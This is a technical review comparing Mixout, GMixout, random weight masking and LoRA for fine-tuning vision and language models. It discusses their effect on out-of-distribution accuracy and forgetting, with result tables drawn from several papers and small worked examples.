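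## Why does Mixout do well on some vision models and badly on others?

Two papers from one Montreal research group report conflicting results for Mixout on images. In *High-Rate Mixout*, a single Mixout run roughly matches the average of 18 separately fine-tuned models on unfamiliar image domains. In *Revisiting Mixout*, the first version of their GMixout paper, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) found that standard Mixout on CLIP did worse than LoRA and random masking, and on some tests worse than full fine-tuning. Both papers used a revert probability of 0.9 for vision transformers, so this setting can't explain the conflict.

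### One run against eighteen

The first paper uses five DomainBed datasets, holding out one domain for testing each time. The researchers fine-tuned ResNet50, a convolutional network, with p = 0.8, and ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, with p = 0.9. For comparison, they averaged the weights of 18 models from a hyperparameter search, following the DiWA recipe. Scores are OOD accuracy in per cent.

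| Dataset | ResNet50, full fine-tuning | ResNet50, 18 models averaged | ResNet50, Mixout | ViT-S/16, full fine-tuning | ViT-S/16, 18 models averaged | ViT-S/16, Mixout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 87.66 | 89.21 | 87.94 | 86.04 | 88.38 | 86.79 |
| VLCS | 79.64 | 79.83 | 79.40 | 79.83 | 80.52 | 79.27 |
| OfficeHome | 70.46 | 71.74 | 72.14 | 71.14 | 72.95 | 72.58 |
| TerraIncognita | 52.62 | 55.68 | 58.42 | 42.30 | 45.09 | 45.51 |
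| DomainNet | 48.48 | 48.40 | 47.69 | 47.49 | 48.38 | 47.45 |
| Average | 67.77 | 68.96 | 69.12 | 65.36 | 67.06 | 66.32 |

On ResNet50, Mixout has a higher average than every other method, including an ensemble of the 18 models' outputs (68.80). That lead comes entirely from TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera photographs from four locations. Without that dataset, Mixout averages 71.8, against 71.6 for full fine-tuning and 72.3 for the averaged weights. On the transformer, Mixout achieves a little over half the gain from averaging 18 models. The true share may be slightly higher, because the supplement to *High-Rate Mixout* gives results for the four camera locations that average 47.16, not 45.51.

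The compute comparison also makes Mixout look somewhat better than it should. The 18 models were a by-product of tuning, while Mixout needed its own search over learning rates and nine values of p. A developer who has already run a search can average the resulting models with almost no extra compute.

The paper attributes the large gain on TerraIncognita to the dataset's varied inputs, which favor models with many redundant features. Mixout also reduced the variation between runs, with the standard error over three seeds on ResNet50 falling from 2.33 to 0.66. Mixout gained nothing on DomainNet or on VLCS, whose four domains consist mostly of ordinary photographs. Averaging 18 ResNet50 models also gained almost nothing on those two datasets, as one would expect if there was little variance between runs to remove. However, the two methods differed on PACS, where averaging helped and Mixout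 barely did.

### Why ResNets need whole filters swapped

A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, so neighbouring positions in its output carry much the same information. If Mixout reverts individual weights at random, most of that information still gets through, and the noise does little to regularise the network. *High-Rate Mixout* therefore reverts or keeps each filter as a whole. On OfficeHome, this raised ResNet50's OOD accuracy by 1.6 points over reverting individual weights, which did about as well as full fine-tuning. On the transformer, reverting individual weights worked about as well as reverting all of a neuron's outgoing weights together.

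ResNet50 also tolerates less swapping. Its accuracy peaked at p = 0.8 and dropped sharply at 0.9, whereas the transformer kept improving. A convolutional layer has far fewer filters than a transformer layer has neurons, so the noise can average out over fewer units, as in the previous section's example of one weight and a hundred.

Reverting weights to their pretrained values matters as much as the randomness. On ResNet50, ordinary dropout at a rate of only 0.1 lowered OOD accuracy on OfficeHome by 5.4 points compared with full fine-tuning. Dropping whole filters instead made the accuracy drop smaller but did not eliminate it.

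### Mixout on CLIP

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on one data source at a time. Standard Mixout averaged 67.3% out of distribution on DomainNet, 5.8 points above full fine-tuning but 1.7 below LoRA and 2.1 below random masking. It averaged 54.4% on the ImageNet variants, two points below full fine-tuning and six below random masking. On iWildCam's new cameras, it scored 32.9, compared with 36.4 for full fine-tuning.

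The results conflict partly because the papers compare Mixout with different methods. On DomainNet, Mixout beats full fine-tuning by much more with CLIP than in the DomainBed experiments, but it looks poor with CLIP because LoRA and random masking do better still. *High-Rate Mixout* compared it with LoRA only once, on OfficeHome with the small transformer, where Mixout scored 72.58 and LoRA 71.48. Both papers used LoRA at rank 64, but the small transformer's layers are half as wide as ViT-B/16's, so the same rank restricts them less.

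Mixout does worse than unconstrained training on ImageNet and iWildCam, so those results need another explanation. The two set-ups differ in several ways that could matter.

| | DomainBed experiments | CLIP experiments | Tested separately for Mixout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | labelled ImageNet photographs, by DomainBed convention | captioned images from the web | partly |
| Model size | 22 to 26 million weights | 86 million weights | no |
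| Training domains | three to five together | one | no |
| Amount of training | 5,000 steps, or 15,000 on DomainNet | 10 or 20 epochs, about 25,000 steps on ImageNet | partly |
| Learning rates tried | three, from 0.00001 to 0.00005 | four, from 0.00001 to 0.01 | no |

**Pretraining data.** Aminbeidokhti and colleagues repeated two of the DomainNet experiments with a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled image dataset with about 21,000 classes. The table gives OOD accuracy after training on photographs and on sketches.

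| Method | CLIP, photographs | CLIP, sketches | ImageNet-21k, photographs | ImageNet-21k, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2 | 62.4 | 55.1 | 58.0 |
| LoRA | 66.5 | 71.0 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| Random masking | 66.8 | 72.0 | 54.2 | 59.2 |
| Mixout | 66.5 | 69.8 | 55.8 | 59.4 |

With ImageNet-21k weights, Mixout no longer trails the other methods, mostly because their lead over full fine-tuning shrinks. LoRA and random masking beat full fine-tuning by six to ten points with CLIP, but by two at most with ImageNet-21k. CLIP was pretrained on many sketches and paintings, so fine-tuning can remove more useful skill, and methods that preserve that skill more strictly gain more. Pretraining data therefore probably explain some of Mixout's poor ranking on CLIP. The evidence comes from two training domains, with margins of about a point.

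**Amount of training.** Aminbeidokhti and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on subsets of ImageNet. Each cell gives ID accuracy followed by average OOD accuracy.

| Training images per class | Full fine-tuning | Mixout |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 72.7 / 48.1 | 74.2 / 54.2 |
| 50 | 74.7 / 47.7 | 76.0 / 54.1 |
| 100 | 76.9 / 48.8 | 77.6 / 54.3 |
| 200 | 78.7 / 49.3 | 79.1 / 54.0 |
| All (about 1,280) | 83.7 / 56.5 | 82.7 / 54.4 |

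Mixout beats full fine-tuning on both ID and OOD accuracy at every dataset size up to 200 images per class, but loses on both with the full dataset. More data improves full fine-tuning's OOD accuracy but does not change Mixout's. Training for 30 epochs instead of 10 on the full dataset cut Mixout's OOD average from 54.4% to 50.8% and its ID accuracy from 82.7% to 81.8%. LoRA's OOD average did not change with the longer training, and random masking's fell by 0.6 points.

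These results fit the DomainBed table quite well. Four of its datasets have between 10,000 and 25,000 images. Mixout lowered ResNet50's accuracy on the fifth, DomainNet, which has 587,000 images and a training run three times as long. In the BERT experiments, Mixout also helped only on small datasets. The amount of training is the best supported of the differences listed, although it doesn't obviously explain the result on iWildCam, which is far smaller than ImageNet.

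Mixout's performance may depend on the number of training domains. Training on photographs, paintings and clip art together penalizes features that work in only one style. A model trained only on photographs gets all its information about other styles from the pretrained weights θ0. The coefficients in Mixout's penalty come from the fine-tuning loss, so with a single training domain the penalty may not keep weights that matter only for other domains close to their pretrained values. Nobody has tested this by varying only the number of domains. Both papers use DomainNet, but with different networks and different sets of styles.

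A larger network has more overlapping units, so the same p should restrain it less. The experiment with a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, did not include standard Mixout because Mixout needed too much memory. Some indirect evidence suggests that p = 0.9 restrains ViT-B/16 too weakly. When Aminbeidokhti and colleagues moved the weights of the Mixout model trained on sketches halfway back to the pretrained weights θ0, OOD accuracy rose from 69.8% to 75.7%, and ID accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The LoRA model reached 75.6% after the same interpolation, which therefore removed Mixout's disadvantage on that domain.

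With stronger data augmentation, the Mixout CLIP model trained on photographs gained 2.3 points ID and lost 2.9 OOD, while LoRA and random masking each changed by less than a point on both measures. A change in the selected learning rate may explain Mixout's result. The rates tried on CLIP were far apart, and switching to a higher one would produce such a shift, but the paper does not give the rates it selected.

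### Mixout as an ensemble of subnetworks

On OfficeHome, Mixout improved OOD accuracy more than L2-SP, which penalizes distance from θ0. Full fine-tuning scored 70.46% on ResNet50 and 71.14% on the transformer. Adding L2-SP raised these to 70.62% and 71.19%, whereas Mixout reached 72.14% and 72.58%. If Mixout worked only by keeping weights near θ0, L2-SP should have done about as well, so the gap gives some reason to look for a second mechanism. However, *High-Rate Mixout* does not list the penalty's strength among the tuned settings, so a stronger penalty might have done more.

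The proposed mechanism is an ensemble inside a single run. Each random draw defines a subnetwork, in which some weights have moved and the rest are at their pretrained values. Training with a new draw at every step therefore trains a very large family of subnetworks that share weights. The final model uses the stored weights θ, which are the average of all the subnetworks' weights θ̃. For a network with output f, a first-order expansion gives

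f(θ̃) ≈ f(θ) + ∇f(θ)ᵀ(θ̃ − θ).

The last term averages to zero over the draws because the mean of θ̃ is θ. So one pass through the network with θ gives nearly the same output as averaging the predictions of all the subnetworks. The same argument connects soups to ensembles.

The neglected terms grow with the squared distance between θ̃ and θ. The variance in the previous section implies that this distance is typically √(p/(1 − p))·‖Δ‖, which is three times the length of the whole update at p = 0.9. The approximation is therefore safe only if the update is very small, and it gets worse as p increases.

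*High-Rate Mixout* tests whether a single pass with the stored weights matches the ensemble it is supposed to imitate, by drawing subnetworks at test time and averaging their predictions. On OfficeHome's training domains, averaging about 50 subnetworks was enough to match the single pass. On the held-out domain, Art, the single pass was still about one point more accurate than an average of 100 subnetworks. The paper suggests this is because unfamiliar images depend on combinations of features that rarely survive together in one subnetwork, while the stored weights contain all of them.

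Pairs of subnetworks gave different answers on 28% of images from the training domains and 43% of images from Art. The paper takes this increase as a sign of useful diversity under distribution shift, but some of it would happen anyway because less accurate models have more room to disagree.

R-Adapter, an earlier method for CLIP-like models, uses similar ideas. It adds small trainable modules to a frozen network, drops them at random during training and averages their weights over time. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024), which presents R-Adapter, also describes the result as an ensemble of subnetworks.

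### Two faults in standard Mixout

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues argue that two features of standard Mixout limit what this ensemble can achieve.

Mixout redraws its mask at every step, so each subnetwork gets only one gradient step. That is too little for the subnetworks to develop different errors, so their predictions stay highly correlated. In the error decomposition from the section on soups, high covariance limits how much averaging can reduce error.

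Mixout also reverts weights to θ0 throughout training. At p = 0.9, every subnetwork has about nine-tenths of its weights at their pretrained values, however long training has run. This is a handicap when the pretrained model is bad at the task, because adapting to the task then depends almost entirely on the remaining tenth. The pretrained model is bad at iWildCam, and Mixout scored lower than full fine-tuning there even on ID data (43.5 against 46.5).

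The fixed anchor explains the ImageNet result less well. Mixout had the lowest OOD average of the methods tested, even though CLIP is already good at ImageNet's classes and a steady pull towards θ0 should therefore protect OOD accuracy. Mixout also forgot heavily, scoring 58.9% on the five other tasks, almost nine points below random masking. This may be because standard Mixout eventually changes every weight, and its pull on each one depends on how much that weight matters to ImageNet. Weights that matter little to ImageNet but a lot to flowers or sketches could drift a long way over 25,000 noisy steps. No published experiment has measured this drift weight by weight.

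### How GMixout works

GMixout changes both features. It keeps each mask for k steps, and it lets the anchor move. The procedure is as follows:

1. Set the anchor a to θ0 and the update Δ to zero. Draw a random mask M that makes each weight trainable with probability 1 − p.
2. Train for k steps with this mask. The network runs with the weights a + (M ⊙ Δ)/(1 − p), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so weights outside the mask stay at the anchor.
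3. Move the anchor part of the way to the newly trained weights: a ← λa + (1 − λ)(a + Δ), which equals a + (1 − λ)Δ.
4. Reset Δ to zero, draw a new mask and return to step 2.

The formula printed in *Revisiting Mixout* averages the anchor with Δ alone. Taken literally, this would shrink the pretrained weights towards zero, so step 3 gives the form needed for a moving average of weights.

Each update moves the anchor a fraction α = 1 − λ of the way from its old value to the new weights. At λ = 0.5 it moves halfway. With λ near 1 it would hardly move, and with λ = 0 it would move all the way to the new weights.

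Aminbeidokhti and colleagues used λ = 0.5, a trainable fraction of 0.1 and about 30 masks per run, which makes k about 830 steps on ImageNet. Each weight is trainable under three of the 30 masks on average, and only about 4% of weights (0.9³⁰) are never trainable. GMixout therefore changes nearly all the weights, whereas random masking leaves 90% of them at θ0 throughout training.

After many intervals, the anchor is θ0 plus (1 − λ) times the sum of all the interval updates. GMixout slows the move away from the pretrained weights, but nothing in the procedure pulls the anchor back to θ0 or limits the final distance. Even so, tripling the training time on ImageNet lowered GMixout's OOD average only from 60.7% to 60.1%, while standard Mixout's fell by 3.6 points.

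With the same network, data and p, GMixout had higher OOD scores than standard Mixout on all three main benchmarks: 72.3 versus 67.3 on DomainNet, 60.7 versus 54.4 on the ImageNet variants and 37.0 versus 32.9 on iWildCam. So random reversion can work on CLIP, and much of the earlier trouble came from how standard Mixout applied it.

Resetting Δ also saves memory. Only a tenth of the weights have a non-zero update at any time, so the program can store only those updates, while standard Mixout has to store one for every weight. *High-Rate Mixout* estimates that Mixout needs only about 70% of the computation of full fine-tuning, because reverted weights need no gradients. But an ordinary implementation computes those gradients and then discards them. When Aminbeidokhti and colleagues timed one, a training step took 142 milliseconds, compared with 70 for full fine-tuning, and used slightly more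 memory. GMixout took 123 milliseconds and cut memory use from 3.2 to 2.6 gigabytes.

### Which change matters

The error decomposition suggests that using more masks should lower variance, because there are more subnetworks to average, and that longer intervals should lower covariance, because each subnetwork develops further from the others. In a run of fixed length, more masks mean shorter intervals, so the best k should lie in the middle. A high p reduces the overlap between masks. At p = 0.9, two masks share only a tenth of their trainable weights, compared with half at p = 0.5.

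Aminbeidokhti and colleagues offer the decomposition as a diagnostic tool, not as a proof that GMixout works. The theorem behind it concerns separate runs of the same kind, but each GMixout interval starts from the anchor left by the previous one. The final weights are also the last anchor, not an equal average of all the anchors. Support for the design therefore has to come from experiments, the most informative of which fine-tune CLIP on DomainNet's sketches.

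| Method | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 62.4 |
| Moving anchor without masking | 68.3 |
| Standard Mixout | 69.8 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 72.8 |
| GMixout, default settings | 75.3 |
| GMixout, longer intervals | 76.2 |

The moving anchor alone improves on full fine-tuning by about six points, and masking adds another seven. Neither the moving anchor alone nor standard Mixout reaches the zero-shot score, but GMixout exceeds it. The gain from longer intervals supports the argument about redrawing too often and shows that the default was not the best setting for this dataset. On DomainNet's photographs, lengthening the intervals up to 500 steps improved both ID and OOD accuracy.

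The effect of λ depends on the task. On DomainNet's photographs, a higher λ raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy, as expected when the anchor stays closer to θ0. iWildCam didn't show this pattern, probably because pretrained CLIP has so little skill on that task to preserve.

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues kept λ = 0.5 on every dataset, which counts in the method's favour because a developer without OOD data could not have tuned λ for each task. They chose the trainable fraction after initial experiments on DomainNet's photographs and sketches, so the scores on those two domains may be slightly inflated. GMixout beats standard Mixout by about as much on ImageNet and iWildCam, which are cleaner tests.

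## How well does it work to train only a random subset of the weights?

Random masking is similar to Mixout but simpler. It chooses the trainable weights at random once, before training, and freezes the rest. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, showed that the trainable fraction can be tiny if the learning rate is much higher than usual. They studied how few weights fine-tuning needs and did not test out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

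### How the mask works

Each weight becomes trainable with probability s, independently of the others. The program stores only the positions of the trainable weights and the change in each. Adding these changes to the pretrained weights θ0 after training gives an ordinary network of the original size.

This saves memory but not necessarily time. With s = 0.1 on CLIP ViT-B/16, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues measured 2.5 gigabytes of memory use, compared with 3.2 for full fine-tuning, but each training step took 112 milliseconds instead of 70.

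### How few weights are enough

Xu and Zhang fine-tuned OPT, a family of language models, on 11 language tasks with 1,000 training examples each. They trained only a random subset of the weights in the query and value matrices of the attention layers. The table gives the average score over the 11 tasks for each trainable fraction, measured as a share of the whole model. The last column gives the best learning rate, from a search over powers of ten, for the 13-billion-weight model when classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

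| Trainable fraction | 125 million weights | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (full fine-tuning) | 62.4 | 70.2 | 75.8 | 0.000001 |
| 10% | 63.3 | 71.7 | 76.6 | 0.00001 |
| 1% | 62.5 | 71.3 | 75.9 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 62.1 | 70.9 | 75.8 | 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 60.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.001% | 57.0 | 66.7 | 75.2 | 0.1 |

LoRA, with 0.05% to 0.24% of the weights, averaged 62.0, 70.8 and 75.9. The largest model lost less than a point when only 0.001% of its weights, about 130,000, were trained.

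Differences of a point or so in this table mean little. For example, the largest model averaged 75.5 with 5% of its weights trainable, about a point below its score with 10%, and a single dataset accounts for the whole gap. The averages also hide some large losses. On SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage, the smallest model fell from 62.4 to 41.9 at the smallest trainable fraction.

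Matching full fine-tuning takes more trainable weights when the training set is larger. On MultiRC, another reading task, training 0.01% of the weights in the 1.3-billion-weight model worked about as well as full fine-tuning with 1,000 examples (68.8 against 67.6). With all 27,000 examples, training 0.01% of the weights scored only 74.5, against 81.2 for full fine-tuning.

Xu and Zhang also fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on five image datasets. When they trained 1% of the weights, in-distribution accuracy came within 0.2 points of full fine-tuning on all five. With 0.01%, this accuracy fell from 96.7% to 93.3% on satellite images.

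### Why the learning rate has to rise

In the table, the best learning rate rises tenfold each time the trainable fraction falls tenfold. Xu and Zhang explain this with a linear model that has many more weights than training examples. Gradient descent on such a model is stable only if the learning rate is below 2/λ, where λ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Training only a random fraction s of the weights multiplies λ by about s, so the highest stable learning rate grows by a factor of about 1/s.

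A high learning rate is also necessary because the solution is further away. In the linear model, a lower bound on the squared distance from θ0 to the solution also grows by about 1/s. As predicted, sparser masks gave lower curvature in the OPT models, and the trained models ended further from θ0 even though fewer weights had changed. Low learning rates could still work with many more training steps, so they usually failed because training was too slow.

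### Illustration: a hundred weights

Training fewer weights can move the model farther from its pretrained weights θ0. Suppose a task requires the sum of 100 weights to rise by 100. If full training moves each weight by 1, the distance from θ0 is √(100 × 1²) = 10. If only ten weights are trainable, each has to move by 10, and the distance is √(10 × 10²) ≈ 32.

If the loss is half the squared error in the sum, its largest curvature equals the number of trainable weights. The highest stable learning rate for gradient descent is therefore 2/100 = 0.02 in full training and 2/10 = 0.2 with the mask. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so at the same learning rate the masked model would need ten times as many steps as full training.

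Suppose also that an old skill depends on five of the 100 weights, and that its loss is the sum of their squared changes. Full training always gives a loss of 5. With the random mask, there is a 58% chance that none of the five weights is trainable, in which case the loss is zero. But each of the five that is trainable adds 100 to the loss, so the expected loss is 50. A mask can therefore leave many narrow skills unharmed and still do more damage on average.

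The example assumes that full training moves the weights only as far as the task requires. In practice, noise also moves weights that don't need to change for the task, and a mask prevents most of that drift. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

### One fixed mask that failed and one that worked

The two papers that compare a fixed mask with Mixout report opposite results. On OfficeHome, *High-Rate Mixout* first tried a fixed mask at the same rates as Mixout, which left 10% of the small transformer's weights trainable and 20% of ResNet50's. Training diverged. With only 10% of the weights frozen, OOD accuracy was still low.

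| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-S/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 70.46 | 71.14 |
| Fixed mask, 90% trainable | 67.25 | 68.92 |
| Mixout, a new mask at every step | 72.14 | 72.58 |

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues trained a fixed random tenth of CLIP's weights without such trouble, and this beat standard Mixout on DomainNet, the ImageNet variants and iWildCam. Mixout did better on CivilComments, their only text dataset, where a BERT model scored 67.6% on its worst group with Mixout and 56.8% with random masking.

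Rescaling might explain the divergence. Mixout's division by 1 − p corrects an average over many masks. A fixed mask leaves no average to correct, so at p = 0.9 the division only makes each displacement ten times larger. With Adam, this has the same effect as a learning rate ten times higher. *High-Rate Mixout* does not specify whether the fixed mask used rescaling. But rescaling can't easily explain the low scores at p = 0.1, where the factor is only 1.11. If the final network omitted the factor, the result would be the same as interpolation with α = 0.9, which should reduce OOD accuracy only slightly.

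The lower range of learning rates in *High-Rate Mixout* doesn't explain the results either. Too low a learning rate would make a model trained with a sparse mask learn slowly, not diverge. With 90% of the weights trainable, the best learning rate should be almost the same as for full fine-tuning.

Model size may matter at p = 0.9, since the networks in *High-Rate Mixout* are much smaller than ViT-B/16, and smaller OPT models performed less well with sparse masks. But even the smallest OPT model lost no performance with 10% of its weights trainable, and size should matter little when 90% are trainable. Pretraining also differs, but random masking stayed within about a point of full fine-tuning even with ImageNet-21k weights.

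A network with a random tenth of its weights frozen should behave much like one with none frozen, so deficits of two to three points suggest a problem specific to that set-up, perhaps in the implementation. *High-Rate Mixout* concludes that redrawing the mask is necessary. Its results support this for OfficeHome with the settings used, but the CLIP results show that it isn't true in general. Neither paper tested a sparse fixed mask without rescaling on the smaller networks over a wide range of learning rates. That test would show whether the method itself fails on those networks.

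When Aminbeidokhti and colleagues raised the trainable fraction from 1% to 10% in the CLIP experiments, ID accuracy rose and OOD accuracy fell. They recommend about 10% as a compromise.

### Random weights or chosen ones?

Xu and Zhang found that training randomly scattered weights worked better than one simple alternative, training whole columns of each weight matrix. The gap was especially large with few trainable weights. When 0.001% of the weights were trainable, the largest OPT model averaged 75.2 with scattered weights and 71.5 with columns. Choosing weights deliberately should still beat drawing them at random if some weights suit a task better than others.

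A more elaborate approach comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can match it when trained alone. Retault and Berreby (2025), in *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters*, searched for such a subnetwork within the update to a 1.7-billion-weight language model. The task was to recognise handwritten digits given as grids of numerals. The original model scored about 9%, close to guessing. They trained a full update, discarded its less promising entries, reset the rest and trained again, repeating this until 3.46% of the entries remained.

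The full update reached 99% accuracy. Accuracy declined as the researchers removed entries, and at one stage it was only slightly higher than with a random mask containing 3.46% of the entries. The selected and random subsets showed similar amounts of forgetting on three tests of older skills, so several extra rounds of training brought no clear benefit. The evidence is weak because each result comes from a single run.

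Both sparse methods caused less forgetting than QLoRA, particularly on school mathematics problems. But QLoRA applies LoRA to a model stored at 4-bit precision, and reducing the precision lowered the model's score on those problems from 43.7% to 19.9% before any fine-tuning. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a sparse update preserves more than a low-rank one.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the most carefully matched comparison in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Qwen model with LoRA on five tasks in turn: code, medicine, law, mathematics and creative writing. They compared two masks, one containing the entries with the largest gradients on 64 calibration examples and the other random.

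LoRA complicates the comparison between random and gradient-based masks. Its update is the product BA of two thin matrices, and B usually starts at zero. The gradient for A is proportional to Bᵀ(∂L/∂W), so it is also zero at the start. A mask based on initial gradients therefore selects entries only from B, whereas an ordinary random mask selects from both matrices. Sun and colleagues removed this difference by having each mask select exactly 10% of the entries in B, about 1.65 million.

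Forgetting here is the rise in loss on each of the first four tasks between the end of training on that task and the end of the whole sequence. It averaged 0.294 with the random mask and 0.449 with the gradient mask, and the random mask led to less forgetting with all seven seeds. The medical task accounted for 80% of the gap, and there was no reliable difference on the legal task.

The gradient mask fitted each new task slightly better, so it may have lost more accuracy partly because it started from a higher level. Both masks also used the same learning rate, although weights with large gradients may need a lower one. On the two multiple-choice tasks, the difference in lost accuracy was indistinguishable from zero, and the 95% interval included an advantage of up to 4.8 points for the gradient mask. The experiment gives little reason to do the extra gradient calculation, but it doesn't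 establish that random masks preserve more accuracy. It also measures the loss of skills learned earlier in fine-tuning, not of those learned in pretraining.

### Random subsets in reinforcement learning

Random masks also work in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a language model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and each update makes the better answers more likely. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on mathematics and on sorting names. They drew 20 random masks, each leaving 1% of the weights trainable. Nearly all matched or beat full training, although any two masks shared only about 1% of their weights.

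Performance held up with as little as roughly 0.05% of the weights trainable, but fell sharply at 0.01%. The learning rate again had to rise, from 0.000001 for full training to 0.0001 with 1% of the weights trainable. Masked runs collapsed more often than full training runs. At the same budget, random masks performed better than training only the first or last layer.

Adewuyi and colleagues argue that each step of this training changes the model's behaviour only slightly, so only a few directions in weight space matter, and training almost any random subset of the weights can move the model in those directions. They estimated about 44 such directions for the smaller model. This helps explain why many masks work, but not how many trainable weights a mask needs, since performance had already dropped sharply at about 49,000, far more than 44.

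Reinforcement learning also seems to leave most weights unchanged, even when all of them can be trained. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that it changed only 5% to 30% of the weights in ten models trained with seven algorithms. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the weight matrices. Runs with different seeds or data changed the same weights more often than chance would predict, so the changed weights are not a random subset, even if training a random subset is sufficient.

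Some of this sparsity comes from rounding. Models often store weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.000001 is lost in rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that over 99.4% of weights looked unchanged after each step in bfloat16, while small changes accumulated in a more precise copy. Rounding doesn't explain all of the sparsity, because *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found fewer changed weights after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning at the same precision.

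According to *The Path Not Taken* (2025), reinforcement learning tends to avoid changing the principal weights, those most important to the strongest directions of each matrix. A random mask leaves some of these weights trainable and freezes many of the weights that training would otherwise have changed. Adewuyi and colleagues therefore expect random masks to cause more forgetting than full reinforcement learning, but they did not test this.

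The learning rates are also a concern. If each trainable weight moves in proportion to the learning rate, training 1% of the weights at 100 times the learning rate moves the model ten times as far from θ0, in Euclidean distance, as full training does.

Choosing the weights deliberately might reduce this risk. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) used Fisher information, the measure of importance that EWC uses, to select masks before training, and kept much of the gain from full reinforcement learning. No one has yet tested whether such masks also preserve the model's earlier abilities.

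## Does LoRA's low rank protect what the model already knew?

Like random masking, LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It can still change every entry of a weight matrix, but the changes must follow a small number of shared patterns. In several studies, models forgot less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but in some of those studies they also learned less.

### The low-rank update

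For a pretrained weight matrix W0 with m rows and n columns, LoRA uses the weights

W = W0 + (α/r)·BA,

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α is a constant that sets the scale. (It has nothing to do with the α of interpolation.) Training changes only A and B. Every column of BA is a combination of the r columns of B, so the update has rank r at most.

CLIP ViT-B/16 has weight matrices of size 768 × 3072. Full fine-tuning trains all 2,359,296 entries of such a matrix. LoRA with r = 64 trains 49,152 entries in B and 196,608 in A, a total of 245,760, or about 10% as many.

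A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training begins at exactly the pretrained model. After training, a developer can add (α/r)·BA to W0 and get an ordinary network of the original size. On ViT-B/16, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues found that LoRA cut memory use from 3.2 to 2.3 gigabytes but lengthened each training step from 70 to 78 milliseconds.

LoRA limits the rank of the update but not its size. Suppose a pretrained matrix's largest singular value is 10, and fine-tuning adds an update with Frobenius norm 12 in directions that the matrix hardly uses. If the update has rank 1, its single direction has a singular value of 12, which is now the largest in the matrix. If the update spreads evenly over 144 directions, each has a singular value of only 1, since √(144 × 1²) = 12, and the old directions still dominate. Both models are equally far from θ0, so a low-rank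 update can disturb a matrix more visibly than a full-rank update of the same norm.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) analysed a simplified theoretical model of attention with a low-rank update. Their results also suggest that forgetting depends on the size of the update and starts abruptly above a certain threshold.

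### When LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning

Comparing how much two methods forget is of little use if one has barely learned the new task, and LoRA needs different settings from full fine-tuning to learn well. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen language models, with a separate search over learning rates for each set-up. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets when it was applied to all the layers, especially the feed-forward layers that hold most of the weights, and had enough trainable parameters for the amount of information in the data. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning and depended little on rank.

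In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines explains this by comparing the amount of information in the training signal with the number of trainable parameters. A run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each yields at most 320,000 bits if each attempt gives one bit, right or wrong, while a rank-1 update to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million trainable parameters. These experiments measured only learning, so they do not show whether LoRA still forgets less than full fine-tuning when it learns as much.

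### Less forgetting, often with less learning

The best-known evidence that LoRA protects older skills comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, on code and on mathematics, using billions of tokens of raw text or a smaller set of questions with answers. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. To measure forgetting, they averaged the model's scores on three tests of common sense and school science. The table gives each method's best score on the new skill and its score on the older skills late in training. LoRA has rank 256 except where noted.

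| Training data | New skill, full fine-tuning (%) | New skill, LoRA (%) | Older skills, full fine-tuning (%) | Older skills, LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

After training on code, LoRA preserved much more of what the model already knew than full fine-tuning did. On mathematics, it preserved less than a point more, and with raw text it learned nine points less. Lowering the rank reduced both forgetting and learning. With rank 16, the model scored only 35.8% on code questions after four epochs.

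Biderman and colleagues also tried ordinary weight decay and dropout in the attention layers on the code questions. Neither reduced forgetting, whereas LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot much less. They did not test a penalty on distance from θ0.

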